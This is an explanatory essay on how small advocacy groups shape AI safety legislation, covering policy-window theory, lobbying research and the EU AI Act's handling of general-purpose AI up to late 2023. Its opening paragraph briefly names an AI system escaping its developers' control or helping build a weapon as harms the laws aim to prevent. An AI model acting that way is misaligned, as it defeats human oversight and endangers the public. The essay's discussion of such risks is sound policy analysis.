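# How small advocacy groups influence AI safety legislation

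## How policy windows, policy entrepreneurs and focusing events are supposed to work

AI safety legislation aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a system helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developers' control. Since 2023, a few dozen advocacy groups, many with only a handful of staff, have campaigned for such laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the US Congress and several American states. Technology companies with far more money have usually opposed these laws. Some bills passed and others failed, and people who followed them closely still disagree about how much the groups affected the outcomes.

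Part of the disagreement is about whether a small group can bring about the moment when a legislature is ready to act, or can only be prepared when it comes. People also dispute whether the groups are small, since several draw on wealthy donors. Political scientists have studied the question of timing for four decades, mostly in fields such as health, transport and disaster policy. They share a vocabulary for it, though they don't always define the terms the same way. Most of that vocabulary goes back to John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied how subjects reach the agenda in Washington and published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984.

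### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon built on the "garbage can model" of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. They describe "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", alongside decision makers looking for work, in a passage reprinted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). In this model, problems and solutions arise independently and are matched partly by chance. Kingdon applied the idea to the federal government and divided its activity into three largely separate processes, or streams. Nikolaos Zahariadis, who later extended the account to other countries, named it the multiple streams framework.

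The problem stream consists of the matters that compete for policymakers' attention. Kingdon distinguished problems from conditions, which people put up with. A condition becomes a problem once people think government should do something about it. Ten deaths a year on a stretch of road may pass for bad luck for decades, until someone points out that a neighbouring country halved such deaths with a crash barrier. Kingdon lists comparison with other countries as one way this change happens (Knaggård, 2015, *The Multiple Streams Framework and the Problem Broker*). People also compare conditions with an ideal or reclassify them, for example from "accident" to "negligence". Officials learn of problems through indicators such as death rates, feedback on existing programmes, and sudden events.

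The policy stream holds the proposals. Specialists in agencies, universities, legislative offices and interest groups draft, criticise and combine them, often for years and before anyone in power has asked for a solution. Kingdon called the mixture a "primeval soup" because most ideas die in it and the survivors tend to be new combinations of familiar parts. Advocates also have to accustom people to an idea through papers, speeches, testimony and private conversation, which Kingdon called "softening up". This work has little visible effect at the time, but it may matter later, when lawmakers want a text within weeks and choose one they have already heard of.

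The political stream covers the national mood as politicians perceive it, the balance of organised interests, and who holds office. Its make-up varies by country. In *Alive and Kicking at 40*, a review of the framework's first four decades, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg explain that in parliamentary systems parties take precedence over mood and interest groups, and party experts can also help shape the proposals. For the European Union, they find it unclear whether a national or a European mood exists at all.

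### Windows, and why they close

In Kingdon's account, a subject rises on the agenda when someone joins a recognised problem to an available proposal at a receptive political moment. He called this coupling, and the short period that allows it a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs are the advocates who do the coupling. They invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in a proposal in the hope of some return, which may be no more than seeing the policy adopted. They may promote a proposal for years and then attach it to whatever problem is prominent. Knaggård observes that if policymakers reject the combination, entrepreneurs can try again later, go to a different venue, or couple the proposal to another problem.

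According to Zohlnhöfer in *Multiple Streams and Policy Change*, a policy window opens either when a problem is urgent (or people think it is) or when politics changes, for example through a new government, a shift in public opinion or a new party system. Budgets and elections open some windows on known dates, but others open without warning.

Policy windows do not stay open long. A summary in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, lists Kingdon's reasons: the problem seems to have gone away, people decide the effort is not working, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or supporters have no single proposal to back. A weak law can therefore hurt a campaign more than a defeat, because legislators who have passed something may consider the subject closed.

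Kingdon wrote mainly about getting issues onto the agenda, but most advocates also want a bill adopted. *Straightening the three streams* (Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer, 2015) added a second coupling to cover that decision. An agenda window is a chance to get an issue seriously considered, and a decision window is a chance to get a particular bill adopted. In Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's summary of the argument, political entrepreneurs, rather than policy entrepreneurs, lead the second coupling. They are ministers, legislators or other leaders whom policy entrepreneurs have convinced, and they may not have helped develop the idea. They look for a majority and use concessions, package deals and manipulation to win over or get around veto actors, meaning anyone whose refusal can stop the bill.

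An outside group can do much of the agenda-setting work itself, but in a decision window it depends on a legislator. To win a majority, that legislator may have to give up the clause the group cared about most.

### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a crisis or disaster that calls attention to a problem, but also for a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, thinks that too broad, and Birkland (2018) argues the point at length. His own definition dates from 1997, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote it in full. On that definition a potential focusing event has these features:

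- It is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The timing condition matters because officials who hear of an accident when everyone else does have no head start in deciding how to present it. Birkland called these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

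DeLeo and colleagues tested the definition of a focusing event on COVID-19. They counted entries in the Congressional Record and stories in the *New York Times* about several infectious diseases from 1995 to 2020, and found that the pandemic had a profound effect on both. But it did not fit the classic definition, because experts had expected something like it, it unfolded over months, and it was not confined to one place. Officials normally learn about slow harms like this through indicators. Yet DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp distinction between focusing events and indicators, since indicators that accumulate fast enough can push a subject onto the agenda much as a sudden disaster does.

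Attention also does not reliably lead to legislation. School shootings in the United States repeatedly reach the agenda but seldom change policy, which DeLeo and colleagues attribute to the many competing accounts that rival advocates release after each one. They also cite evidence that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that experience accumulated over several events, including those in nearby jurisdictions, does more to open them. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often work after an event to expand the issue or contain it. An event favours the side better placed to explain it, which may not be the side that wants a new law.

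### Entrepreneurs, brokers and who opens the window

Knaggård, a political scientist, thought Kingdon had said too little about the people who frame a condition as a public problem and work to make policymakers accept that frame. She proposed a separate role for them, the problem broker. A problem broker argues that something must be done but may leave open what, whereas a policy entrepreneur argues for a particular policy. One organisation can play both roles, because they are defined by the task.

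Her main illustration is Bert Bolin, a Stockholm meteorologist and the first chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bolin believed that scientists should inform politicians but not recommend policies. He tried to win political attention for climate change in 1975, with limited success. He persisted through the 1980s, and from 1986 to 1991 he was an expert attached to the Swedish government's executive office. Others in Sweden persistently promoted a rival frame that stressed natural causes, but they lacked his access and scientific standing, and their version received little attention.

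This kind of framing limits what policy entrepreneurs can do later, because each definition of a problem allows only some solutions. The central question about small advocacy groups is whether such framing can also open a policy window.

In Kingdon's account, policy entrepreneurs wait for windows to open. One of his interviewees compared advocates to surfers waiting for the big wave, who can have the board ready and paddle hard but do not make the wave. Kingdon also held that the source of an idea explains less than the climate in government and its receptivity to that type of idea. Later writers give advocates a larger role. Brookings says a window may open from outside, through a crisis, or from inside, through the efforts of policy entrepreneurs. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney 2017) includes framing the problem among the entrepreneur's tasks. Zohlnhöfer holds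 that a window can open because people *perceive* a problem to be urgent, and perception is what a broker works on. Knaggård does not go as far as saying that brokers open windows. She says they set the stage on which entrepreneurs act and need a sense of when windows are coming.

The two views lead to different predictions about political attention. If groups can only wait, attention should stay roughly flat through years of briefings and rise when an event or an election comes, and it should rise about as much in places where no group had been working. If framing helps to open windows, attention should climb before any event in places where brokers were active, or the same event should open a window in one legislature but not in another. Most real cases probably fall in between, with an event alarming lawmakers after someone has already convinced them of what such an event would show.

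### An example: the Oil Pollution Act of 1990

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about eleven million gallons of crude oil. The accident meets each of Birkland's criteria. It was sudden, harmful and rare on that scale, the damage was concentrated on one stretch of coast, and the public and Congress saw the pictures at the same time.

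The policy stream already contained proposals, and the softening up was over. Members of Congress had introduced oil spill liability bills for more than a decade, and the idea of stronger tanker hulls dated from the 1970s. Bills had stalled largely over whether federal law should preempt (displace) state laws, including those that made polluters pay more. George Mitchell of Maine, who opposed preemption, had become Senate majority leader that January.

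The subject was already on the agenda before the spill, so the spill opened a decision window more than an agenda window. Further tanker spills off California and Texas in 1990 kept it open. Legislators who had bills ready coupled them to the disaster. The second coupling then required a concession, so the final act left states free to impose stricter liability. President George H. W. Bush signed it in August 1990. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking a long deadlock and the act with substantially changing how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

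Congress probably would not have passed the act for some years without the spill, given how long the bills had stalled. After the spill, it would almost certainly have passed something even without the people who had drafted those bills, though it might have been a narrower law about Alaska or tanker crews. The entrepreneurs' contribution is therefore clearer in the act's contents than in its passage.

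### Telling a window from a story about a window

That account is easy to tell because the outcome is already known, which leads to the standard objection to the framework. If a scholar decides that a window was open because a bill passed, the claim that bills pass when windows open is circular, and no case could count against it. *The garbage can model*, a handbook chapter on Kingdon's approach, reports the complaint that the framework labels events without explaining them, and judges it better at showing when an agenda changes than how or why.

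The number of studies using the framework does not show that it is sound, because the vast majority are case studies, which leave an author free to pick out the facts that fit. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg cite a count of 645 articles that applied it between 2000 and 2022. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, quote an earlier review which found that scholars use the same words without sharing the definitions. Defenders have replied by stating hypotheses. The main one is that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and an entrepreneur promotes the change. Because this hypothesis is about likelihood, a single case can neither prove nor disprove it.

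Some kinds of evidence would go further towards an answer. The most direct would come from windows identified by their causes, such as a change of government, an election date or an event that met Birkland's criteria on the day it happened, rather than by their results. The count would then have to include windows in which no proposal passed. Drafts, vote counts, internal memos and other records from before the outcome would also help, since people's recollections become more flattering once a bill has succeeded. Researchers could also compare a session in which a proposal failed with a later one in which the same people promoted the same text, or compare two legislatures that faced the same event when only one had an organised group at work.

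None of this alone shows that a group *opened* a window. Attention must also have risen after the group's work and before the rival causes, and lawmakers should be able to say where they got the idea. The groups' own accounts are useful for dates but are weak evidence of who deserves credit, because an organisation that depends on donations has reason to claim victories. Opponents also have reason to exaggerate a group's power.

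### Measuring resources and influence

A resource-poor group is one with little money, staff or access to officials compared with its opponents on the same bill. An organisation with twenty employees may therefore be resource-poor when it opposes a major industry association but not when it opposes a volunteer campaign.

Budget means what the group spends on lobbying, research and advertising on the issue during the period of the bill. It is harder to define when a donor also funds allied organisations or election spending, and much of the disagreement over whether AI safety groups are poor is about whether to include those sums. Staff means the people who work on the legislature in question, who can number two or three in a much larger organisation. Access is harder to count, but signs of it include meetings with decision makers, invitations to testify and former officials on the payroll.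 The best sign may be that a legislator asks the group for a draft.

Money buys staff and often access, but people can also have access without much money. Bolin had no campaign budget, and his influence came from his government position and reputation. In Knaggård's study of climate policy, brokers who worked in government or had established contacts there found it easiest to influence how officials saw the problem. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, she treats influence as depending on resources and the skill and willingness to use them. She thinks interest organisations often have less authority than scientists but partly make up for it with time and persistence. She also says brokers with few resources may succeed where no stronger competitor has taken an interest. If she is right, small groups should do best early, before an industry has noticed the bill.

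"Influence" needs dividing as well, because a group can have a great deal of one kind and none of another.

| Influence on | What the group changes | Evidence for it | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agenda | Whether lawmakers seriously consider the issue | Hearings, debates or bills that follow the group's approaches and draw on its material | An event that would have raised the issue anyway |
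| A bill's content | What the bill requires | Wording that appears in the group's draft before it appears in the bill | An idea that several groups and officials already shared |
| Passage | Whether the bill becomes law | Votes or a signature that moved after the group's work, in records from the time | A majority that already existed |
| Blocking | Whether a bill or clause fails | Support that fell away after the group's objections | The work of a stronger opponent on the same side |

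The oil spill did the most to get the bill passed, but the defenders of state law prevailed on its content. The table includes blocking because much of ordinary lobbying consists of it. *Interest groups in multiple streams* distinguishes interest groups, which aim to veto change and are able to, from policy entrepreneurs, who want a policy enacted, and problem brokers, who insist that the status quo must change. Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one, because supporters have to get it through committee, floor votes, often a second chamber, and a signature, while opponents need to win at only one of those points. Companies that dislike an AI safety bill start with this advantage, and the small groups have sometimes had it too, as when they opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025.

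## What earlier research found about money and small groups

Political scientists studied whether the richer side wins in legislatures long before anyone lobbied on AI. Their evidence, mostly from Washington and Brussels, suggests that money matters most in determining which issues get lobbied on at all, and in disputes that few people follow. In an open contest between two organised sides, the richer one wins less often than most people assume.

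### Why small groups should lose

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why small groups can out-lobby larger ones. Suppose a safety rule would save ten million people five dollars each and cost one company the same total, fifty million dollars. The company will hire lobbyists, but no beneficiary gains enough to spend an afternoon supporting the rule. Each can also leave the work to others and still benefit, which economists call free riding.

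Olson allowed for exceptions, such as groups that offer members a private benefit or can compel people to join. Jack Walker, who surveyed Washington associations in the early 1980s, added another exception when he found that many citizen groups had started with money from foundations, government or wealthy individuals. Olson's argument is therefore mainly about which groups form, and is a weaker guide to how a small group will fare once somebody has paid for its staff.

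Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), looked at outcomes. They took 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in US federal policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question they estimated support among people on median incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile. They also recorded where a list of powerful interest groups and industries stood, and turned those positions into a score:

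net alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups in favour and O the number opposed, with lukewarm groups counting half. The logarithm gives each extra group on a side less weight than the one before. The first group on a side moves the score by 0.69, while the eleventh moves it by about 0.09. Gilens and Page assumed this pattern rather than discovering it, though it may be realistic.

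In a statistical model that included all three influences, the coefficient was 0.76 for the preferences of the affluent, 0.56 for the groups' positions and 0.03 for the preferences of average citizens. The last of these is indistinguishable from zero. The predicted chance that a change would be adopted was 16% when five groups strongly opposed it and none favoured it, and 47% when groups strongly supported it.

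Gilens and Page then separated business groups from "mass-based" ones, meaning unions and membership organisations. Business groups had a coefficient of 0.43 and mass-based groups 0.24. They wrote in their summary that mass-based groups have "little or no independent influence", which is hard to reconcile with a coefficient that is statistically significant and more than half the size of the one for business groups. They also found that individual groups of each kind were about equally influential. Business did better mainly because roughly twice as many business groups took part in each issue.

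Gilens and Page's results are less discouraging for small groups than the study's reputation suggests, but they are only indirect evidence about such groups. Their mass-based groups include the National Rifle Association and AARP, the lobby for older Americans. They did not measure any organisation with only a few staff.

### The dispute over the statistics

Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things from government. Across the 1,779 questions, their support correlates at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for survey error that affects both measures. Bashir (2015) argued that their method could not reliably separate the influence of two groups with such similar preferences. He simulated data in which average citizens had substantial influence, with a true coefficient of about 0.4, and ran the same kind of regression. In more than 20% of the runs, the regression estimated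 their influence at practically zero.

Gilens replied that correlation between predictors makes estimates less precise but does not bias them, and that the published margins of error already included this imprecision. He also reran Bashir's code and found two faults. Bashir had generated his outcomes on a continuous scale and then converted them to yes or no, which shrank the coefficients he meant to test. He had then kept only the 5% or so of his artificial datasets that resembled the real data in certain respects, and citizens' influence happened to look weak in those. Without these two steps, the misleading result appeared in under 1% of runs.

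The reply deals well with the simulation, but it does not overturn Bashir's simpler finding that average Americans got their way on 47% of the 185 issues where they and affluent Americans took opposite sides. Gilens's general answer to figures like this, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, is that getting the policy you want differs from influencing it. People can get what they want because someone more powerful happens to agree with them. The same caution applies to advocacy groups. If a governor would have signed a bill anyway, a group that campaigned for the signature got what it wanted without influencing that decision.

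Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, showed that Gilens and Page's result depends heavily on how much of the correlation is attributed to survey error. Nobody knows the true amount, but Enns thinks their estimate is almost certainly too high. In his view, the data cannot show which income group policymakers listen to. They also cannot show anything about the very rich, he argues, because a household at the 90th income percentile is roughly one with two schoolteachers.

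Enns therefore treated the public as a single body and tested it alongside the interest groups. Public opinion had a coefficient of 3.11, business groups 2.37 and mass-based groups 1.11. He used a different kind of regression, so his coefficients cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones, but the ratios within each study can be. In both analyses, mass-based groups have about half the weight of business groups. The long dispute over the average citizen's influence has left this finding largely unchanged.

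### Following the issues lobbyists work on

Poll questions tend to cover prominent subjects, but most lobbying concerns obscure ones. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), whose book *Lobbying and Policy Change* came out in 2009, started with lobbyists rather than polls. They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each about the most recent issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade relations with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes.

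The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. They sorted 2,221 participants into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together.

According to the book's description at Chicago Reference, 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. In *Does Money Buy Power?* (2007), an earlier paper from the project, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues found that rich organisations were no more likely than poor ones to be on the winning side. Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors, a university magazine, that the team was "all shocked".

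Two of their cases show how a rich side can lose. In the first, telephone companies and trade associations set out in 1999 to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills. They had nearly a hundred allied groups, well-connected lobbyists and no organised opponents. The House passed their bill in May 2000 with only two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and the session ended before the bill became law. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had made the cut affordable was gone.

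In the other case, the banking industry had tried for decades to stop the expansion of credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members. The banks had far more money, many lobbyists and contacts in every congressional district. They usually lost, because the public liked credit unions and a federal agency existed largely to keep them financially sound.

### Why a weak link does not make money powerless

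The correlation is weak partly because money was fairly evenly divided between the sides. Poorer citizen groups often allied with richer companies or professional bodies, contributing members and public legitimacy. A group with no money of its own may therefore have been on a well-funded side. Large spending by one side also tends to mobilise the other, and organisations have most reason to spend heavily when they expect a hard fight. Both tendencies would hide even a large effect of money.

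Existing policy also reflects earlier contests. If an industry won favourable rules twenty years ago, it can keep them just by blocking change. A study of attempts to change the rules will miss most of what the industry gained, because those gains were already in place when the study began.

The sample is also limited to issues that somebody was already lobbying on. A review from the Cato Institute notes the study's conclusion that money secures a place in Washington lobbying even if it does not bring victory, and that the concerns of the poor are missing from the congressional agenda. Rich organisations can also work on many subjects at once. Political scientists writing for Good Authority found that citizen groups have fewer resources and must concentrate on the biggest and most contentious battles. Business can lose several of those and still do well on the quieter ones.

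Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reconciles the two bodies of research by distinguishing a small top tier of entrenched groups, whose positions do influence policy, from total spending, which largely cancels out between the sides. The figure of under 5% is also less striking next to Gilens and Page's results. Their model, which included the affluent, the public and interest groups, explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Yet in the same model, group support had a large effect on a proposal's chances, so a factor can explain little of the overall variation and still matter.

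### Lobbying as help for legislators who already agree

If money rarely changes votes, lobbyists need some other reason to spend it. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff offered one in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). Legislators care about more subjects than they have time for. In Hall and Deardorff's model, lobbyists supply free labour to legislators who already share their goals, rather than buying votes or trying to change minds.

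In a simplified version, a legislator has 100 staff hours and spends 40 on AI and 60 on housing. An advocacy group offers her 30 hours of drafting, research and vote counting that she can use only on AI. If she leaves her own staff where they are, AI gets 70 hours. If she moves 10 of their hours to housing, AI gets 60. Either way, AI gets more hours than before, even though her opinions haven't changed.

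A legislator who dislikes the bill would have no use for the help. The model therefore predicts that lobbyists will spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be odd if their purpose were to change minds. Leech and colleagues saw much the same thing in their interviews, where lobbyists and sympathetic officials behaved like one team. One organisation began its campaign by sorting the House into 223 firm opponents, 131 firm supporters and 81 in between. It gave the list to friendly party whips (the members who count and gather votes), and its supporters in the House then approached their undecided colleagues and did most of the persuading.

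An expert who can draft a technical definition may be more useful to a legislator than a large advertising budget, which is encouraging for small groups. Money can still matter without buying votes, because it pays for staff who help legislators. A company with fifty lobbyists can help fifty legislators, while a group with two employees has to choose carefully, since helping a legislator who has no influence over colleagues achieves little.

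The model leaves out persuasion, which may be a serious omission when the subject is new. A legislator who has never thought about a risk has no settled position to subsidise. A problem broker has to interest the legislator in the risk before anyone can assist.

### When poorer groups do better

E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people join it. The side losing a private dispute has a reason to involve more people, which the winning side has a reason to prevent. Business tends to prevail when few people are watching, so poorer groups gain from making a dispute public, though they can't control who joins and may attract new opponents as well as allies.

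Most issues never become public in this way, so a group that relies on public attention needs something unusual to happen. In *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, Baumgartner and Leech (2001) counted the organisations lobbying on 137 randomly chosen US issues. The median issue attracted 15 groups, while eight issues attracted more than 300 each. The busiest 5% of issues accounted for over 45% of all lobbying, and the quietest half for less than 3%.

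In *Influence, Affluence and Media Salience* (2020), Stevens and De Bruycker tested the effect of media attention in the European Union by interviewing lobbyists about specific legislative proposals. They found that economic resources helped organisations gain influence much more on issues with little media coverage than on heavily covered ones. One weakness is that their measure relies partly on lobbyists' beliefs about influence, but the pattern is what Schattschneider would have expected.

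#### The defeat of ACTA

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, or ACTA, was an international treaty on enforcing copyright, patents and trademarks. The European Commission negotiated it with the United States, Japan and other governments, and the music, film and branded-goods industries supported it. Digital-rights groups with small budgets criticised the talks for years because they thought the treaty threatened privacy and free expression online, but few people outside the field paid attention.

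That changed in January 2012, when the EU and 22 of its member states signed the treaty. Protests began in Poland and spread across Europe in February. More than two million people signed a petition against the treaty, and several governments suspended ratification. In July, the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

Andreas Dür and Gemma Mateo, in *Public Opinion and Interest Group Influence* (2014), concluded that the citizen groups had defeated better-funded opponents by mobilising the public. Politicians who had seen little risk in supporting ACTA began to worry about voters. The groups' years of preparation probably helped too, since they had analyses and arguments ready when journalists and protesters wanted them.

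Other circumstances also helped the groups. Campaigners in the United States had just stopped two copyright bills after large websites went dark in protest, so many young Europeans already knew the issue. The Parliament had gained the power to veto trade agreements only in 2009. The groups also needed only a rejection, so they did not have to agree on an alternative treaty and find a majority for it. ACTA is good evidence that groups with little money can block a measure once it becomes famous, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have passed one.

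#### Existing policy and allies in government

Baumgartner and colleagues found that one of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending existing policy. Gilens and Page's data also suggest that existing policy has an advantage. Interest groups took a position on 1,357 of the proposed changes, and most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%. Even proposals with strong support from both the affluent and the interest groups became policy only 56% of the time.

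This advantage belongs to whoever wants to keep the current rules. It favors companies that want no law until a legislature passes one, and then it favors the groups that wanted the law, because an industry seeking repeal has to assemble a majority. An early statute may therefore be worth more to a small group than its provisions alone would be, provided it is not so weak that legislators lose interest in the subject.

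Allies inside government help with both kinds of fight. About 40% of the advocates Baumgartner and colleagues identified were government officials, and many lobbied other officials as actively as any outsider. Officials can schedule hearings and put bills to a vote, which no outside group can do, whatever its budget. The credit unions' small budget mattered less because a regulator was on their side. These allies also make a group's influence harder to measure, because a group may look powerful when the legislator it helped was already determined to act.

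### Do advocates open windows or only use them?

The case studies that make up most of the multiple streams literature are a poor test of whether policy entrepreneurs make a difference. Researchers usually start with a policy that changed and look for whoever promoted it, and they nearly always find someone. Such studies show how entrepreneurs work, but not how often the same work fails to change policy. Michael Jones and colleagues, who reviewed 311 applications of the framework in 2016, also found that many used only some of its parts.

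Baumgartner's random sample includes failed campaigns as well as successful ones. All 98 issues had at least one organisation working on them, yet most campaigns for change failed, so an active advocate is clearly not enough to open a decision window. The campaign to repeal the telephone tax had a ready proposal, money and almost no opposition in the House, but it failed because of the Senate calendar and then the federal budget.

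Michael Mintrom came closer to a direct test in a 1997 study of school choice, which lets parents pick a school outside their neighbourhood. He asked education specialists in 48 US states whether anyone there had acted as a policy entrepreneur for the idea, and tracked what the legislatures did from 1987 to 1992. States with an entrepreneur were more likely to consider school choice and to adopt it, even after he allowed for factors such as elections, union opposition and the example of neighbouring states.

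Mintrom's study is better evidence than a success story because it includes states where the idea made no progress. But entrepreneurs may have gone where legislators were already receptive, and the specialists may have remembered advocates better in states where it had progressed. The result supports the view that entrepreneurs make a policy window more likely to open, particularly for getting an idea considered, but it doesn't show that they can open one whenever they want.

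The Progressive Policy Institute quotes Baumgartner and colleagues as finding policy change on significantly more issues after four years than after two. Persistent advocates may have worn down resistance, or they may have had no effect and the longer period may have included more elections and crises that led to change.

Together these studies lead to several predictions that the history of AI legislation can check:

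- **Blocking should be easier than passing.** Small groups should do best when they defend an existing law or oppose a new measure. A run of strong bills passed over the united opposition of industry would count against this.
- **Company money should matter most in the details.** Its effect should be largest on definitions, exemptions and delays that few people follow, and smallest on famous votes. If companies win the public votes as easily as the quiet amendments, salience is doing less than Stevens and De Bruycker found.
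- **The legislators who carry the bills should have cared already.** Hall and Deardorff's model predicts that groups will supply them with drafts and expertise. A legislator who had no interest in the subject before a group's briefing would be evidence of something the model omits.
- **Publicity should attract opponents.** As a bill becomes better known, spending against it should rise, and the group's early advantage of having the field to itself should disappear.
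- **The whole side should matter more than the group's own budget.** Two equally poor groups should have different results if one has a governor, a union or a breakaway company with it.
- **Failed bills should be informative when they return.** A rise in support between sessions without any new event would favour the view that advocates help to open windows.

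## 2021 to 2023: general-purpose AI in the EU Act, open letters and the first hearings

AI safety first came before a legislature because of a gap in a European bill. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act. The proposal classified AI by use. It would ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and require safety checks for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applicants. Most other AI would face few rules or none. The proposal had no category for a model with thousands of possible uses, although OpenAI had released one, GPT-3, ten months earlier. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the omission to a Commission policy paper of February 2020, whose approach the drafters kept.

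The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, each amend a Commission proposal. They then agree on a common text in closed talks called trilogues. A group that fails to persuade one institution can still try the other.

### Getting general-purpose AI into the bill

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, opened a Brussels office in mid-2021. The office had three staff, according to a November 2022 POLITICO report reposted by NEWS.am. FLI published its first position paper on the Act in August 2021. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) put general-purpose systems first. The Future Society, a think tank, was also studying these systems.

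The first change to the text went against the advocacy groups. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, introduced the term "general purpose AI" to state only that such systems would not fall under the Act by themselves. France took over the chair and in May 2022 proposed instead that developers should have to show that their general-purpose systems were accurate, robust and secure, and manage their risks.

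FLI claimed this as a success. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported it under the heading "France backs major FLI position" and mentioned a workshop FLI had just held for parliamentary assistants. But those assistants worked for the Parliament, whereas French officials wrote the proposal in the Council. FLI also published its own draft articles that month, in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), so any shared wording would not show who influenced whom.

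Kai Zenner is a better source because he advised Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the Parliament who thought some of the proposed rules too broad. Zenner told POLITICO that FLI's staff were pragmatic and had legal and technical expertise, though they sometimes worried too much about technology. Busy legislators could use that expertise, as Hall and Deardorff's model of lobbying predicts.

The industry argued that risk depends on use. Because a developer cannot know what customers will do with a general tool, it said, the company that applies the tool to hiring or medicine should follow the rules. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, documents how Google and Microsoft made this case to officials during 2022. Trade associations and the US government joined them. The Commission had at first seen no need to define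 general-purpose AI, because it meant to regulate only high-risk uses.

FLI and its allies replied that a small firm that builds on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or repair the model's faults. In October 2022 FLI published a letter in which ten organisations asked lawmakers to divide responsibility according to each company's control and resources. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) lists European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now among the ten. Both worked mainly on privacy and discrimination, so FLI's position had support beyond its own members.

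The Council adopted its position in December 2022. Governments accepted that developers should have some duties but left the Commission to work out which ones, at least eighteen months later. Schyns called this kicking the can down the road.

By mid-January 2023, members of the Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with 551 lobbyists. Google had 28, the European consumer federation BEUC 18, Microsoft 14 and EDRi 11. FLI was not among the top ten. These are minimum figures, since most members did not have to report meetings, but FLI's influence does not appear to have come from how often it met members.

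### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million users within two months. The release was sudden, and the public and policymakers learned of it at the same time, so it met two of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. But it did no obvious harm, and the possible harms would not fall on any definable community. It drew attention to a capability more than to a danger, so people could disagree about what the problem was.

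Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers realised after ChatGPT that the Act had a significant gap. The Council's record contradicts the strong version of that claim, because governments had already argued about general-purpose AI for a year. Risto Uuk of FLI stresses this earlier work in Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, but also credits ChatGPT with the urgency that produced the Parliament's detailed rules. Advocacy groups had helped get the subject considered, and lawmakers had then postponed it. That delay became much harder to defend once millions of people were using ChatGPT.

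By March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members recorded 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month of 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). In April the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a brief with more than fifty signatories against exempting general-purpose AI from the Act.

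In June the Parliament created a category of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. It required their developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks but did not classify the models as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes that retreat to lobbying. The Parliament's rules were still far more specific than anything the Council had agreed.

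Industry lobbying grew with the publicity. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of MEPs' meetings on AI from 2019 to 2022 and two-thirds in 2023. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, including 84 with companies and trade associations and twelve with civil society.

### The final fight and what survived

In September 2023 The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* proposed dividing models into tiers, with the strictest duties for about ten developers of the most capable models. It suggested using training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, as a rough measure of capability until a better one existed. Developers know this figure in advance because it determines much of their cost.

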